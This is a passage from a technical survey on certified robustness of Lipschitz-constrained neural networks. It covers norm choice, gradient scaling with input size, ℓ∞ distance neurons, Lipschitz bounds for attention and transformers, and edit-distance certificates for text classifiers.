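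Even with these errors fixed, power iteration could still underestimate a layer's norm. Tobler and colleagues therefore switched to Gram iteration and wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. When it shortens a number to save time, it adds an upper bound on the resulting error.

On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new certifier certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. The underestimate from power iteration can therefore be negligible for a network that nobody has manipulated. Attacks put an upper bound of 97.46% on the share of robust predictions, so the certified share was also close to the best possible.

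The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it does not address some floating-point issues. On CIFAR-10, such a network had a certified accuracy of 36.0% at a radius of 0.141, less than half the best unverified results. Computing its Lipschitz bounds took hours.

The most accurate networks have no comparable check. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. After rounding, an orthogonal matrix is generally no longer exactly orthogonal. A strict certificate would need upper bounds on the norm of every rounded matrix and on the rounding errors in the logits.

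## The choice of norm and the number of input dimensions

Certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks cover perturbations up to a given Euclidean length, while most attacks on CIFAR-10 networks limit the largest change to any single input value, which is the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. The Euclidean length can be as large as the ℓ∞ norm times the square root of the number of inputs, so a network with a strong Euclidean guarantee can have almost no guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks.

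### Converting between norms

For any perturbation δ of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The first two quantities are equal when only one value changes, and the last two when all the values change by the same amount. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An ImageNet crop has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values and √d is 388, so even a budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to 6.1.

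In the other direction, a Euclidean certificate of radius r guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. The standard Euclidean test radius of 36/255 becomes 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10, less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, and 0.09/255 on ImageNet. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a Euclidean radius about twelve times the standard one. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 likewise guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, because an attacker can put the whole Euclidean budget into one input value.

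Lipschitz constants depend on the norm in the same way. For a single score, the constant for ℓ∞ perturbations is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is between 1 and √d times the largest ℓ2 norm. If the score is the brightness of one pixel, the constant is 1 in both norms. If the score is the sum of all the pixels divided by √d, the ℓ2 constant is still 1, but the ℓ∞ constant is √d, which is 55.4 on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues therefore write the constant as K with the subscript p→q, where p is the input norm and q is the output norm.

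### How gradients scale with image size

Where a network falls between these two extremes depends on how evenly its gradient is spread over the input dimensions. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the usual random initialisation spreads the gradient evenly, which is close to the worst case for ℓ∞ attacks.

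Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks under these assumptions:

- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the unit, as in the common initialisation that preserves the size of signals.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights in the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Each ReLU is active half the time, whatever the weights are.
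- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. Convolutional networks violate this slightly at the image borders.

A network with one hidden layer of n units shows how the proof works. Let w_ki be the weight from pixel i to unit k, let v_k be the weight from unit k to a logit, and let s_k be 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logit with respect to pixel i is Σ_k v_k s_k w_ki. When this sum is squared, the products of different terms average to zero because the weights are uncorrelated. The n squared terms each average (2/n) · ½ · (2/d), so the total is 2/d.

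Each derivative is therefore typically about √(2/d) in size. The squares of the d derivatives sum to about 2, so the ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not depend on the size of the image. The ℓ1 norm sums d absolute values of order 1/√d, so it grows like √d. Adding a layer of m units multiplies the number of paths from pixel to logit by m and divides the average squared contribution of each path by m, so depth and width do not affect either norm.

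This initialisation also keeps the logits, and hence the margins between them, at about the same size for any d. To first order, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the prediction therefore shrinks like 1/√d. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient by 8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM, predicted growth in proportion to d, but it did not account for weights getting smaller as d rises.

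With a fixed Euclidean budget, the first-order effect of Euclidean attacks stays the same as the input dimension d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead let the budget grow like √d, which keeps the average change per pixel constant. When that average is held constant, the effect grows like √d in every ℓp norm.

### Experiments with resized images

The theorem applies to random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested its prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and spaced out the filter weights so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture. The PGD attack could change each pixel by 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of a brightness level. A first-order theory should work well for changes this small,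 but the results may not carry over to changes of 8/255 of the range.

After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew like √d. Vulnerability grew too, but accuracy on unmodified images was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on size and eventually almost removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. PGD training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

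On the training images, by contrast, the gradient norms fell during training and ended up independent of image size, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training points.

They also compared penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient, using ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range. With penalty strengths adjusted for the norm, the two penalties gave almost the same accuracy and vulnerability. The gradient's ℓ1 norm was nearly proportional to its ℓ2 norm across these networks, as expected if gradients stay spread over many pixels. Training against one norm can therefore protect against another, even when a certificate for the first does not apply to the second.

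### Redundant pixels and distances between images

Copying pixels adds dimensions but no information, and the extra dimensions do not make vulnerability unavoidable. Suppose each pixel becomes a block of k × k copies, and a network averages each block before applying the original classifier. Each derivative is then 1/k² of its original size, but there are k² times as many, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm stays the same and its ℓ2 norm falls by a factor of k. Copying also multiplies every Euclidean distance between images by k, and for this network it multiplies the distance to the boundary by k too, so the network is exactly as robust per pixel as the original.

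Ordinary training doesn't push the weights toward this solution. In a fully connected first layer, every gradient step adds a combination of training images to a unit's weights. All the copies of a pixel have the same value, so their weights change by the same amount, and the random initial differences between those weights remain unless something like weight decay removes them. An attacker can exploit these differences by changing the copies separately. At 256 pixels per side, more than 98% of the input dimensions are directions in which no training image varies. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) more generally connects vulnerability to the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number in which the data vary.

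Real high-resolution photographs are less redundant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, in 12 merged classes, from 256 pixels per side to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in essentially the same way. But PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the additional pixels contained useful information.

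Training can also change the scaling. In theory, averaging groups of *a* values divides the gradient norm by √*a*, and a network that shrinks its input only by averaging would lose the dependence on *d* altogether. In tests with 20 networks per architecture, average pooling made CIFAR-10 networks more robust than max-pooling or skipping positions. However, training made their gradients about ten times as large as at initialisation, and the networks were more vulnerable than the theory predicted.

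More recent measurements show a weaker dependence than √d. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image collections designed to isolate the effect of resolution, with images from 64 to 400 pixels per side. Over this range d grows 39-fold, so under the √d rule the mean squared perturbation needed for an attack should fall by a factor of 39. It fell by a factor of 15 on the VegSeed collection and 5.6 on Food-30. The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation therefore rose, by factors of about 1.6 and 2.7.

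The same paper considers arguments from concentration of measure, which attribute vulnerability to how data spread out in high-dimensional space rather than to the classifier's gradients. It finds that real images violate the assumptions of these arguments because each class occupies a small region.

### Why norm-constrained layers do poorly in ℓ∞

A network can also have a fixed Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations if, in each layer, the absolute values of the weights into any unit add up to at most 1. A perturbation δ can then change each logit by at most ‖δ‖∞, so the certified radius is half the logit margin. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that such networks cannot certify even simple logical functions well.

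Take logical OR, which is 0 if all d inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The all-zero input and an input with a single 1 are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, so an ideal classifier would have an input margin of 1/2 at both. The limit for constrained networks follows from adding up how much each unit changes as the inputs switch on one at a time:

1. When input i changes from 0 to 1, a first-layer unit changes by its weight on that input. Over all d possible switches, these changes add up to at most 1 in absolute value.
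2. A 1-Lipschitz activation function cannot increase any of the changes. A unit in the next layer combines earlier units with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its own d changes also add up to at most 1.
3. The same holds for each logit. The lead of one class over the other involves two logits, so its changes add up to at most 2, and some switch changes it by at most 2/d.
4. That change has to cover the margin before the switch and the margin after it. The smaller margin is therefore at most 1/d, and the certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

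For 784 inputs, the limit is 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that every non-constant function that depends only on how many binary inputs are 1 has a dataset on which no constrained network can do better than this limit. Their theorem does not establish how often photographs require such functions.

With Euclidean constraints, the main objection to ReLU was that it loses part of the signal, and activations such as the absolute value avoid this. In ℓ∞ that remedy fails, because the proof allows any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one unit at a time. With two inputs, for example, the larger one is

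max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

A constrained first layer can compute (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, but the last layer can only give each term a weight of 1/2, so the output is max(a, b)/2. The classifier for OR then has the right boundary, but its certified radius is 1/4 instead of 1/2. As with |x|/2 under Euclidean constraints, a tighter bound than the product of layer norms would recover the full radius. Zhang and colleagues also expect that better bounding methods could avoid their limits, although certification would take more computation.

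Sorting activations avoid the limit too, but the practical version, which sorts only pairs, needs many layers. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a network of M such layers is used to compute the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, its error is at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d for some choice of inputs. For four layers and 784 inputs, that is 0.495, hardly better than the error of 1/2 from a network that always outputs 1/2. Earlier work had used no more than four layers, partly because deeper versions were hard to train. One such network classified 97.0% of MNIST test images correctly, but its certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 was 2.0%.

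### Neurons that measure distance

The year before, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had replaced the weighted sum altogether. Their neuron computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the ℓ∞ distance between its input x and a learned vector w, plus an offset. By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most ε in every coordinate changes the output by at most ε. This holds for each neuron, so it holds for the largest change in the layer and for a stack of layers. The same argument fails for Euclidean distances, because n neurons that each change by ε produce a change of length √n · ε.

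A single distance neuron can compute a maximum. If every entry of w is −1 and b is −1, the inputs 0.2 and 0.9 give max(1.2, 1.9) − 1 = 0.9. The neuron therefore represents OR without loss of scale, and two layers can represent every function of binary inputs.

Training is difficult, however, because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects the output, so the gradient usually has a single nonzero entry. Direct training updated less than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with the ℓ8 distance, raised the exponent gradually to 1,000 and finished with the exact ℓ∞ distance.

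Their 2022 paper introduced SortNet, which generalises the design. Each neuron sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum in which each weight is a constant fraction of the one before. Training avoids the sorting by randomly dropping inputs and taking the maximum of the rest, which gives the same result on average.

The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The first two rows show ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit can take under the budget.

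| Network | Accuracy | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, interval bounds | 48.9 | not reported | 35.0 |
| ReLU, interval and linear bounds | 46.3 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Distance neurons (2021) | 56.8 | 36.2 | 33.3 |
| Distance neurons and a small ordinary network (2021) | 50.8 | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| Distance neurons, improved training (2022) | 54.3 | 41.8 | 40.1 |
| SortNet (2022) | 54.8 | 41.5 | 40.4 |

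Better training of the same neurons added nearly seven points, while the more general SortNet neurons added only 0.3. SortNet's certified accuracy is 1.1 points below its accuracy under PGD, so the certificate misses few truly robust images. But SortNet's accuracy on unmodified images is about 31 points below that of DyART, which offers no proof of robustness. SortNet is fully connected, and the SortNet paper lists convolutional versions as future work.

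Lipschitz networks still led certified training at this budget in 2026. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from a comparison of ReLU methods because Lipschitz-based methods are "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests a seven-layer convolutional network at both 2/255 and 8/255.

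At 2/255, the advantage was already less clear in 2022. The best SortNet version certified 56.9% of images, while a ReLU network checked by an exact solver reached 60.5%. However, certifying the test set took about 100,000 seconds with the exact solver and 8 seconds with SortNet. Randomised smoothing offers little help in ℓ∞, because several theoretical results show that its useful radius is at most on the order of 1/√d.

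## Self-attention and transformers

The networks discussed so far consist mostly of linear layers and simple activation functions, whose Lipschitz constants are known or easy to bound. Transformers, which are used in current language models and many image classifiers, also contain self-attention layers. Standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, however small its weights are, so the product bound cannot be applied.

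### Dot-product attention

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each piece of text or patch of an image. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average computed from the whole sequence. For tokens x_1, …, x_n and learned matrices Q, K and V, output i is

Σ_j P_ij · Vx_j, with P_ij = exp(s_ij)/Σ_l exp(s_il) and s_ij = ⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩/√m,

where m is the number of entries in Qx_i. The vectors Qx_i, Kx_j and Vx_j are the query, key and value. Token i gives more attention to token j when its query lines up with that token's key. Most transformers run several of these "heads" side by side and combine their outputs linearly.

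Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant, and two tokens are enough to show why. Let each token be a single number and set Q = K = V = 1. The first token is 0 and the second is t. Both of the first token's scores are 0, so it attends equally to both tokens and its output is t/2. If the first token moves slightly, the scores separate at a rate of t, which shifts attention towards one of two values that are t apart. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

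t²/4 + 1/2.

The slope, t²/4 + 1/2, is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. With the second token at t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 50 to 99.3. The term t²/4 is the variance of the two tokens under equal attention weights. In general, the slope contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is unbounded when the tokens are unbounded. Adding offsets to the queries and keys does not bound the slope.

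The slope is this large only because the two scores are nearly tied. If the tokens are 1 and 10, the first token puts 99.99% of its attention on the second, and the slope falls to 0.009. An infinite global constant is therefore a poor guide to how steep the layer is at the tokens it actually receives.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that P_ij is proportional to exp(−‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖²/√m). The queries and keys have to share the matrix W, or the constant can be infinite again. With a shared W, every token is at distance zero from itself, so it gives no other token more attention than itself, and it gives distant tokens exponentially little. For the tokens 0 and t, the weight on the second token shrinks faster than t² grows, and the slope never exceeds about 1.3.

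For ℓ∞ perturbations, Kim and colleagues' bound on the Lipschitz constant grows like log n, where n is the number of tokens. For two one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, the bound is 2.11 and the true constant is about 1.60. For Euclidean perturbations, the bound grows like √n · log n. They could not tell whether the factor of √n is necessary, because the steepest slopes they found by optimisation seemed to grow only like log n.

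They tested the layer on predicting the next character of English text. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | 2 layers | Best at any depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| Distance, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance, divided by its Lipschitz bound | 1.246 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The constraint clearly reduces performance in shallow networks, but adding layers makes up most of the difference. Dot-product transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting, whereas both distance-based versions trained with 18. Kim and colleagues wanted Lipschitz attention mainly for invertible networks and did not test it against adversarial attacks in these experiments.

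### Bounds for tokens of limited length

Dot-product attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both the number of tokens and their size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how fast. If every token has length at most R, and A = KᵀQ/√m, the constant of a single head is at most

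√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

For large R, this grows like R²√n. With 100 tokens of length 27.7 and matrices of norm 1, it is about 27,000.

The factor of √n arises when every token gives all its attention to the same token. Moving that token by a distance s then moves all n outputs by s, a total Euclidean distance of √n · s. Castin and colleagues proved that the worst-case constant grows at this rate up to n = 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so no realistic text is long enough to reach this limit. For longer sequences, a different bound applies, which does not depend on n but grows exponentially in R².

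The factor of R² is much less typical and comes from near ties like the one in the two-token example. Castin and colleagues proved that if the tokens have no exact ties for the highest score, scaling them all up eventually brings the slope down to at most ‖V‖√n, which is 10 in the example with 100 tokens. They add that this limit oversimplifies real attention, since each token would attend to only one other. Similar bounds hold for masked attention, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

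They then measured Jacobian norms in single attention layers, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), which is a factor of 2.7 over this range, compared with 7.1 for √n. The norm did grow like √n on artificial inputs made of one token and n − 1 copies of another. In BERT, the token vectors in these inputs were about as long as real ones, but in the random GPT-2, √n growth required vectors of length 100 instead of the usual 27.7.

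The Jacobian norm of the trained GPT-2 did not fit the pattern and could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had token vectors with larger norms. All these measurements cover one layer at a time, so they do not show how slopes combine across the network.

### Layer normalisation

In a standard transformer, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) keeps the tokens' lengths bounded. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Before the learned scaling, every token with 768 entries has length √768 ≈ 27.7. The radius R therefore depends only on the learned parameters, and attention after LayerNorm has a finite Lipschitz constant.

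But the division can be very steep. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, write the Jacobian of the normalisation as

(1/σ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d) · (I − yyᵀ/‖y‖²),

where y is the token after subtracting its mean, σ is its standard deviation, d is its number of entries and 1 is a vector of ones. The two matrices in brackets only remove directions, so the steepest slope is 1/σ. If a token's entries are almost equal, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the slope is 1,000. As σ approaches zero, the slope has no limit.

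Implementations of LayerNorm usually divide by √(σ² + ε) for a small constant ε, and Kim and colleagues showed that this makes its Lipschitz constant finite. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and no learned scaling, the constant is 316, which is of little help in a product bound because 24 such layers would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The bound assumes that every LayerNorm receives a token whose entries are nearly equal, which cannot be typical because LayerNorm divides by a larger number when a token's entries vary more.

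### LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues replaced each part of an image transformer that could make its Lipschitz constant infinite or very large:

- CenterNorm subtracts the mean, as LayerNorm does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Cosine attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1 before using them.
- Residual blocks compute x + αf(x) instead of x + f(x), with α starting at a small value such as 0.2.
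- The initial weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1.

The small α prevents the Lipschitz constant from growing exponentially with depth. If f has constant at most κ in each of M blocks, and α = 1/M, the product bound is (1 + κ/M)^M, which is at most e^κ.

This guarantee is weak because κ can be enormous. Qi and colleagues' Euclidean bound for cosine attention contains a term proportional to 2n(n − 1). With 50 tokens and the other factors equal to 1, this term is 4,900, and e^4,900 is more than 10^2,000. The guarantee also applies only at the start of training, because nothing limits the weights afterwards.

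The changes were intended to stabilize training, and they helped. The smallest version reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the transformer it was based on, and did not need the usual initial period of low learning rates. In shorter runs, restoring LayerNorm stopped the network from converging, and restoring dot-product attention made training diverge. The main experiments did not test robustness.

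### Limiting the weights throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) maintained a Lipschitz bound throughout training. After every step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so they could calculate how much to shrink the largest singular values. They also removed LayerNorm, divided the attention scores by m instead of √m, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the input and the block's output.

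A 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of held-out tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The results were very different for a model with 145 million parameters trained on text from the internet. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest value inside the network on a test batch.

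| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| LipsFormer design | none | 10^130 | 30.1 | 61 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 160 |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10^264, which is far too large to certify anything. But the internal values stayed small, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the network operates far from its worst case. As with ResNet50's product bound, a huge bound is not evidence that the network is very sensitive to its input.

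The robustness test used fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, not transformers. Two networks had the same accuracy of about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under Euclidean attacks. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the bound may not account for the whole difference in robustness.

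### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer in which the variance that makes ordinary attention steep reduces the slope instead. The layer updates a token x using context tokens y_1, …, y_n:

f(x) = x − η · Σ_j P_j · Ay_j, with P_j proportional to exp⟨x, Ay_j⟩.

This layer takes one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on a convex function of x. Its Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay_j under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ay_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x. For example, with context tokens 0 and t, A = 1 and η = 2/t², the slope at x = 0 is 1 − (2/t²)(t²/4) = 1/2, however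 large t is.

This guarantee assumes that the context is fixed. An attacker who changes a whole image changes x and the context together. The layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite, but it depends on the region that contains the tokens and, for a deep network, on the number of layers.

Furuya and colleagues proved that, on a bounded region, transformers built from these layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a fixed Lipschitz constant in the context. The result does not depend on the number of tokens. Like the approximation theorems for 1-Lipschitz residual networks, it does not show that training will find a good approximation.

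Image transformers are easier to constrain than language models because they usually process a fixed number of tokens. Castin and colleagues suggest dividing each attention layer by the bound for that number. Dividing by a bound that covers every length would make the layer almost useless on short sequences. Furuya and colleagues cite several papers that use Lipschitz control to certify transformers, especially for images, including Gupta and Verma (2023) and Menon and colleagues (2025). LipNeXt, the most accurate certified network in the earlier comparison, does not use attention.

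### Distances between texts

A certified radius for an image describes changes that an attacker can make to its pixels. A certified radius around a text's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, is harder to interpret because an attacker who types text can only choose among the embeddings in the vocabulary. If the nearest other embedding is 1.0 away and the certified radius is 0.5, the certificate covers no change to the text.

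A small distance between embeddings need not mean a small change in meaning. For example, inserting "not" can negate a sentence. An insertion also changes the length of the sequence, so the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two texts is undefined. If the shorter text is padded at the end to the same length, every token after the insertion is compared with the wrong token.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured changes to the text itself using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, the distance from "robust" to "robot" is 2.

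Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies convolutions and ReLUs, adds up the results over all positions and computes the logits with a linear layer. To bound it one layer at a time, they needed a distance that also works for the sequences of vectors inside the network. They used an extension of the Levenshtein distance in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. The lead of class y over class j then changes by at most

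G = ‖w_y − w_j‖_r · M(K_1) · … · M(K_l) · M(E)

per edit. Here w_y and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and r denotes the dual of the norm used inside the network. M(E) is the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger. M(K_i) adds up the norms of convolution i's weight matrices, one for each position in its window, because one changed character affects that many outputs. An insertion shifts all later outputs, but the final sum ignores their positions.

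The number of edits that cannot change the prediction is the lead divided by G, rounded down. For example, if the lead is 2.4 and G = 1, the prediction cannot change after one or two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer by its Lipschitz constant during training, so that G was at most 1.

The table gives percentages of test texts. For each dataset, it uses the norm that certified the most texts against one edit. The exact figures come from trying every possible edit, which was feasible only for single edits.

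| Dataset | Accuracy | Robust to 1 edit (exact) | Certified for 1 edit | Accuracy under attack, 2 edits | Certified for 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2, film review sentences | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News, false articles | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

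The certificates are nearly exact on Fake-News, though that test used only 50 articles. On the other datasets, they fail to certify many texts whose classification no single edit can change. However, the Lipschitz certificate took only about 0.01 seconds per AG-News text, while trying every edit took 29 seconds because one text can have more than 85,000 neighbours at distance 1.

The constraint also lowers accuracy considerably, from 86–89% with ordinary training to 63–67% on SST-2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried penalizing G instead. Weak penalties preserved accuracy, but almost no sentences could be certified. With the strongest penalties, up to 55.7% of sentences were certified, but only because the classifier gave nearly every sentence the same answer, which no edit can change.

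These certificates do not yet extend to transformers. Besides attention's unbounded Lipschitz constant, Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify the tokeniser as an obstacle, which groups characters into tokens before they enter the network. Editing one character can change how the tokeniser splits the surrounding text, so a certificate would also need to limit how much the token sequence can change per edit. Transformers that take single characters as input avoid this problem but perform poorly on some character-level classification tasks. The local bounds available for attention use Euclidean or similar distances, and converting them to edit distance remains an open problem.

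## Does bounding the Lipschitz constant treat the cause?

A large Lipschitz constant would be a cause of vulnerability if lowering it, with little else changed, made a network robust. It could instead be another description of vulnerability, or a side effect of whatever leads training to put decision boundaries close to images. Experiments that change the constant, the loss or the training data help distinguish these possibilities.

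### Steepness as a restatement of vulnerability

Suppose a network has a logit margin of m at an image, and its prediction changes at distance r. Over that distance, the original class has lost a lead of at least m over the new one. A lead can shrink by at most √2 times the distance the logit vector moves, so the logits have moved by at least m/√2. The local Lipschitz constant within distance r is therefore at least

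m/(√2·r).

For the ResNet-56 classifier described earlier, which lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, this gives a constant of at least 103. The calculation rearranges the certified radius formula and holds for any training data or method. So once we know that a network with sizeable margins is vulnerable, we learn little more by finding steep slopes near its images.

Steepness alone does not imply vulnerability, however. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps at the hyperplane halfway between them. The slope at the hyperplane is infinite, but moving the boundary away from one point would bring it closer to the other. Some steepness is also unavoidable. If two points of different classes are a distance D apart and both have a logit margin of m, the difference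 between the two classes' logits must change from m to −m between them, so the Lipschitz constant is at least √2·m/D.

If images of different classes were very close together, the minimum Lipschitz constant needed to separate them would explain why trained networks are so steep. If the images are far apart, gentler functions could separate them, and the open question is why training doesn't produce those functions.

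### The same boundary with a constant of 1

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that bounding a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not restrict which decision boundaries it can have. Dividing a network's logits by its (finite) Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing the network's predictions or adversarial examples.

For two classes, almost any decision boundary is provably the boundary of some 1-Lipschitz function. That function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by s changes this distance by at most s, so the constant is 1, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. But if the boundary passes 0.01 from an image, the certified radius there is only 0.01. Bounding the Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the score changes across the boundary, but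 has no effect on where the boundary lies.

Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and an output layer, and it matched the random labels on 99.96% of the training images. With a loss that rewards margins up to a radius of 36/255, it matched 99.8% and was provably robust at that radius on 91% of the training images. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing. A network can therefore have a small Lipschitz constant and wide margins on its training set without having learned anything about the classes. They explain that a classifier can be robust at a training image out to half the distance to the nearest image with a different label, even if the labels are meaningless.

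The boundary a 1-Lipschitz network learns depends heavily on the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy, so a higher τ acts like a larger permitted constant. LiST divides by its temperature instead. The table gives Béthune and colleagues' results, as percentages of test images, for small CIFAR-10 networks trained without data augmentation. The attack was PGD with a Euclidean budget.

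| τ | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |

Between τ = 2 and τ = 8, certified accuracy at 108/255 falls by 21 points, while attacked accuracy falls by only 7. A stronger attack might show a larger drop in attacked accuracy, but much of the loss in certified accuracy seems to come from looser certificates rather than from boundaries moving towards the images. With data augmentation and a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy, so the constraint does not force accuracy as low as the levels in the table.

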